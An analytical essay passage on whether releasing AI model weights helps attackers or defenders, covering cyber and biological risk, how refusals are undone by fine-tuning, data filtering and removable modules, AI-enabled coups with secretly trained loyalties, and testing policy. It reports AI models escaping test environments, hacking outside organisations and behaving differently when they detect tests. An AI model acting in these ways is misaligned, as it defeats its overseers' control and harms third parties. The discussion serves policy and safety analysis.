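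Defenders as a group almost certainly have more compute than criminals, but attackers choose their targets. If a bank spends $1 million on AI security, a small water company spends nothing and a gang spends $10,000, the defenders have outspent the gang a hundred to one, but the gang can still attack the water company. Defenders have a large advantage in being able to share their work, since one fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

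Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis, thinks defenders need wider access for this reason. On his blog, antirez, he writes that open-source maintainers outside the laboratories' cyber programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while people with other motives will get into those programmes or retrain open models. His complaint supports wider access, though a laboratory could address much of it by admitting more maintainers.

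In a British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or to carry out attacks, The Decoder reported. This can help both attackers and defenders who want to simulate an attack, since neither has to remove any safeguards. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused its requests.

Zuckerberg's claim is plausible for software whose owners update it quickly but doubtful for old equipment, at least in the first months after a strong model is released.

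### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei thinks equal access would help attackers most in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to whole populations, which he expects to take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

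Giving everyone the same model doesn't remove this difference. A model may help design a vaccine in a day, but it can't run a factory or vaccinate a city, and an epidemic can spread quickly in the meantime. If infections double every week and nothing else slows them, ten more weeks without a vaccine means about a thousand times as many infections.

Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials, since he expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

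These measures are sensible whatever happens to open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one of them, having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. But they address Amodei's concern only if an attacker needs something that governments can control, and he fears that common materials will be enough. The two men disagree here about a fact of biology. Experts could investigate it, but their findings would not settle anything about open weights in general.

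The past is also a weak guide if would-be attackers lacked skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. Carrying out an attack takes equipment and practice as well as the knowledge these tests measure. Still, some would-be attackers may have failed for lack of advice that a model can now give.

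Biology is the stronger of the critics' two cases. Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy." A company can change a closed model the same day, but once it has published a model's weights, it can change only the next model. It therefore needs to judge the biological risk correctly before the release. The safety report cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

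### Can safeguards survive release?

The critics' second step would fail if developers could publish a model that stayed useless for the worst purposes. Most current safeguards don't meet that standard. People who run a model themselves can switch off the filters around it, and researchers have repeatedly undone trained-in refusals with a little further training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, according to Tse and colleagues, so our insurer might damage its model's safeguards just by training it on flood claims.

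A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering can prevent this kind of retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

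Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. They find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the data, and less well against simple behaviour, such as abusive language, or very specialised topics. An attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

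Another weakness of filtered models is that they can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the prompt or lets them look it up. Sanfilippo thinks the limit on prompt length gives strong protection, because a model can't learn a whole science from one prompt. That argument is weaker now that Muse Spark Open accepts a million tokens, about as much text as several long books.

Amodei mentions another method, which researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic tested in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They added a small, separate module to a neural network for each sensitive field. Training on a virology paper always updated the virology module but updated the shared part of the network only half the time. Much of what the network learned about viruses therefore ended up in the module, which a developer can delete before publishing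 the rest.

The model in the main experiment had 800 million weights and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Removing modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and it produced five versions with different abilities from one training run instead of five.

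The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data. After filtering, the model predicted text in the removed field as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training. With the modules, the figure was still 60 percent, though part of that comes from knowing the language in general.

Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect someone with more data to recover part of it. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, while Muse Spark Open has 163 times as many. They also don't know how the later training that turns a network into a useful assistant would affect the separation.

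Cybersecurity may be the hardest field to remove safely, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If Z.ai had removed cybersecurity knowledge from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would probably have found the model much less useful. The developer could also keep the module for itself and its approved customers. That would be safer, but the developer would then have an ability that nobody who downloaded the model had.

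### How a small group could seize power

The critics' argument assumes that danger comes mostly from people outside the laboratories and governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger from people inside them. Today, anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers, officials and workers, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a few people could seize power without their cooperation.

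The simplest way to concentrate power would be for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Open weights do little to prevent this, because he already controls the weapons the systems would use and the offices they would fill. Open weights might even help him, because he could download a model and train it to obey him without asking a company that might refuse.

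Someone at a laboratory could also train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt. Publishing the weights helps because outsiders can then test the model for as long as they like. It isn't a reliable protection, because testers can't find a loyalty by reading the weights. If they miss one in a popular open model, it could pass into the models that others build from it.

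Open weights help most against the last danger the three researchers describe, in which only a few people have access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. An equally good open model would end that monopoly. But open models arrive months after the closed models they match, and a coup can succeed in days, so the open model could come too late.

Selling access to closed models ends a monopoly sooner than releasing weights does. The researchers also want several institutions to have the strongest capabilities, which a laboratory can arrange without publishing anything. Under either arrangement, though, the laboratory can cut people off in a crisis. A parliament or newspaper with an older open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it, which is the best reason to think open weights protect people against a seizure of power.

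### Accidents and leaks in closed laboratories

Sanfilippo also thinks AI could be extremely dangerous, but he calls open models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading closed laboratory, when staff test a new model or misjudge what it can do.

The incidents of 2026 support him so far. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. But closed laboratories have the strongest models, and people might not notice or report a similar accident with a downloaded model, so these cases don't show that closed laboratories are more careless than open ones.

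His other concern is theft. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there was no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A leak could be worse than a release, because the thief would get the newest model and defenders would not.

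Open weights don't prevent either kind of event. Companies that publish models also test them in private first, and a laboratory that publishes last year's model can still lose this year's. Open models can help the victims recover, as GLM-5.2 did. Sanfilippo's case is a better reason to supervise laboratories than to publish weights, and he draws that conclusion himself. He wants common rules and an international safety organisation because he doesn't think a company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough.

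### Testing, delay and access without weights

| Policy | Effect on misuse | What outsiders get | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Stops models that fail | The weights of models that pass | Control over the next model |
| Delay the weights | Gives defenders time | The same weights, later | Months of exclusive control |
| Publish without dangerous skills | Makes some attacks harder | A model with gaps | The missing skills |
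| Give wide access, no weights | Lets the maker monitor and withdraw | Answers | Nearly all control |

Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. In September, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

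Testers can judge a closed model with its filters in place, but they have to judge an open model by what it could do after a skilled attacker altered it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open models this way. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss by retraining it for harmful tasks, and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits for open releases.

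The White House told companies at a meeting on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, The Straits Times reported. Open models from American companies are reportedly exempt too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The programme therefore covers only models that their makers can withdraw after release, which isn't possible with open weights.

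One problem with testing is that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Another is that whoever runs a mandatory test can keep a model from the public, which is the sort of central power Zuckerberg distrusts. An international body would spread that power. Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China, so he and Sanfilippo are fairly close on this point, though they disagree about almost everything else.

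Some open developers already delay releasing their weights. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The American laboratory Thinking Machines said it would release the weights of a small model, Inkling-Small, after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* supports staged releases and help for defenders, and says the company is studying whether dangerous skills can be separated from general intelligence.

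Delaying a release helps defenders only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If Meta holds back a model for six months and Moonshot releases its equal after four, defenders get four months. Customers also need to know how long they will wait. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent evaluation. In return, antitrust law would let them cooperate on security. An insurer could then plan for the next open model, which it can't do while each release depends on Zuckerberg's decision.

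Offering wide access to a model without releasing its weights keeps the most protection against misuse, because the provider can watch for attacks and close accounts. It doesn't prevent misuse, and laboratories already see attempts at it on their closed services. It also leaves insurers, journalists and parliaments dependent on the provider.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, objects to building superintelligence in any of these ways. After Zuckerberg published his August essay, Aguirre pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought "they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter" (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced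 development and to favour AI tools that people can control. If he is right that nobody could control a superintelligent system, a balance among many such systems would not keep people safe, whether the systems were downloaded or rented. A pause would need much the same international agreement as global testing, and it would not affect models people have already downloaded.
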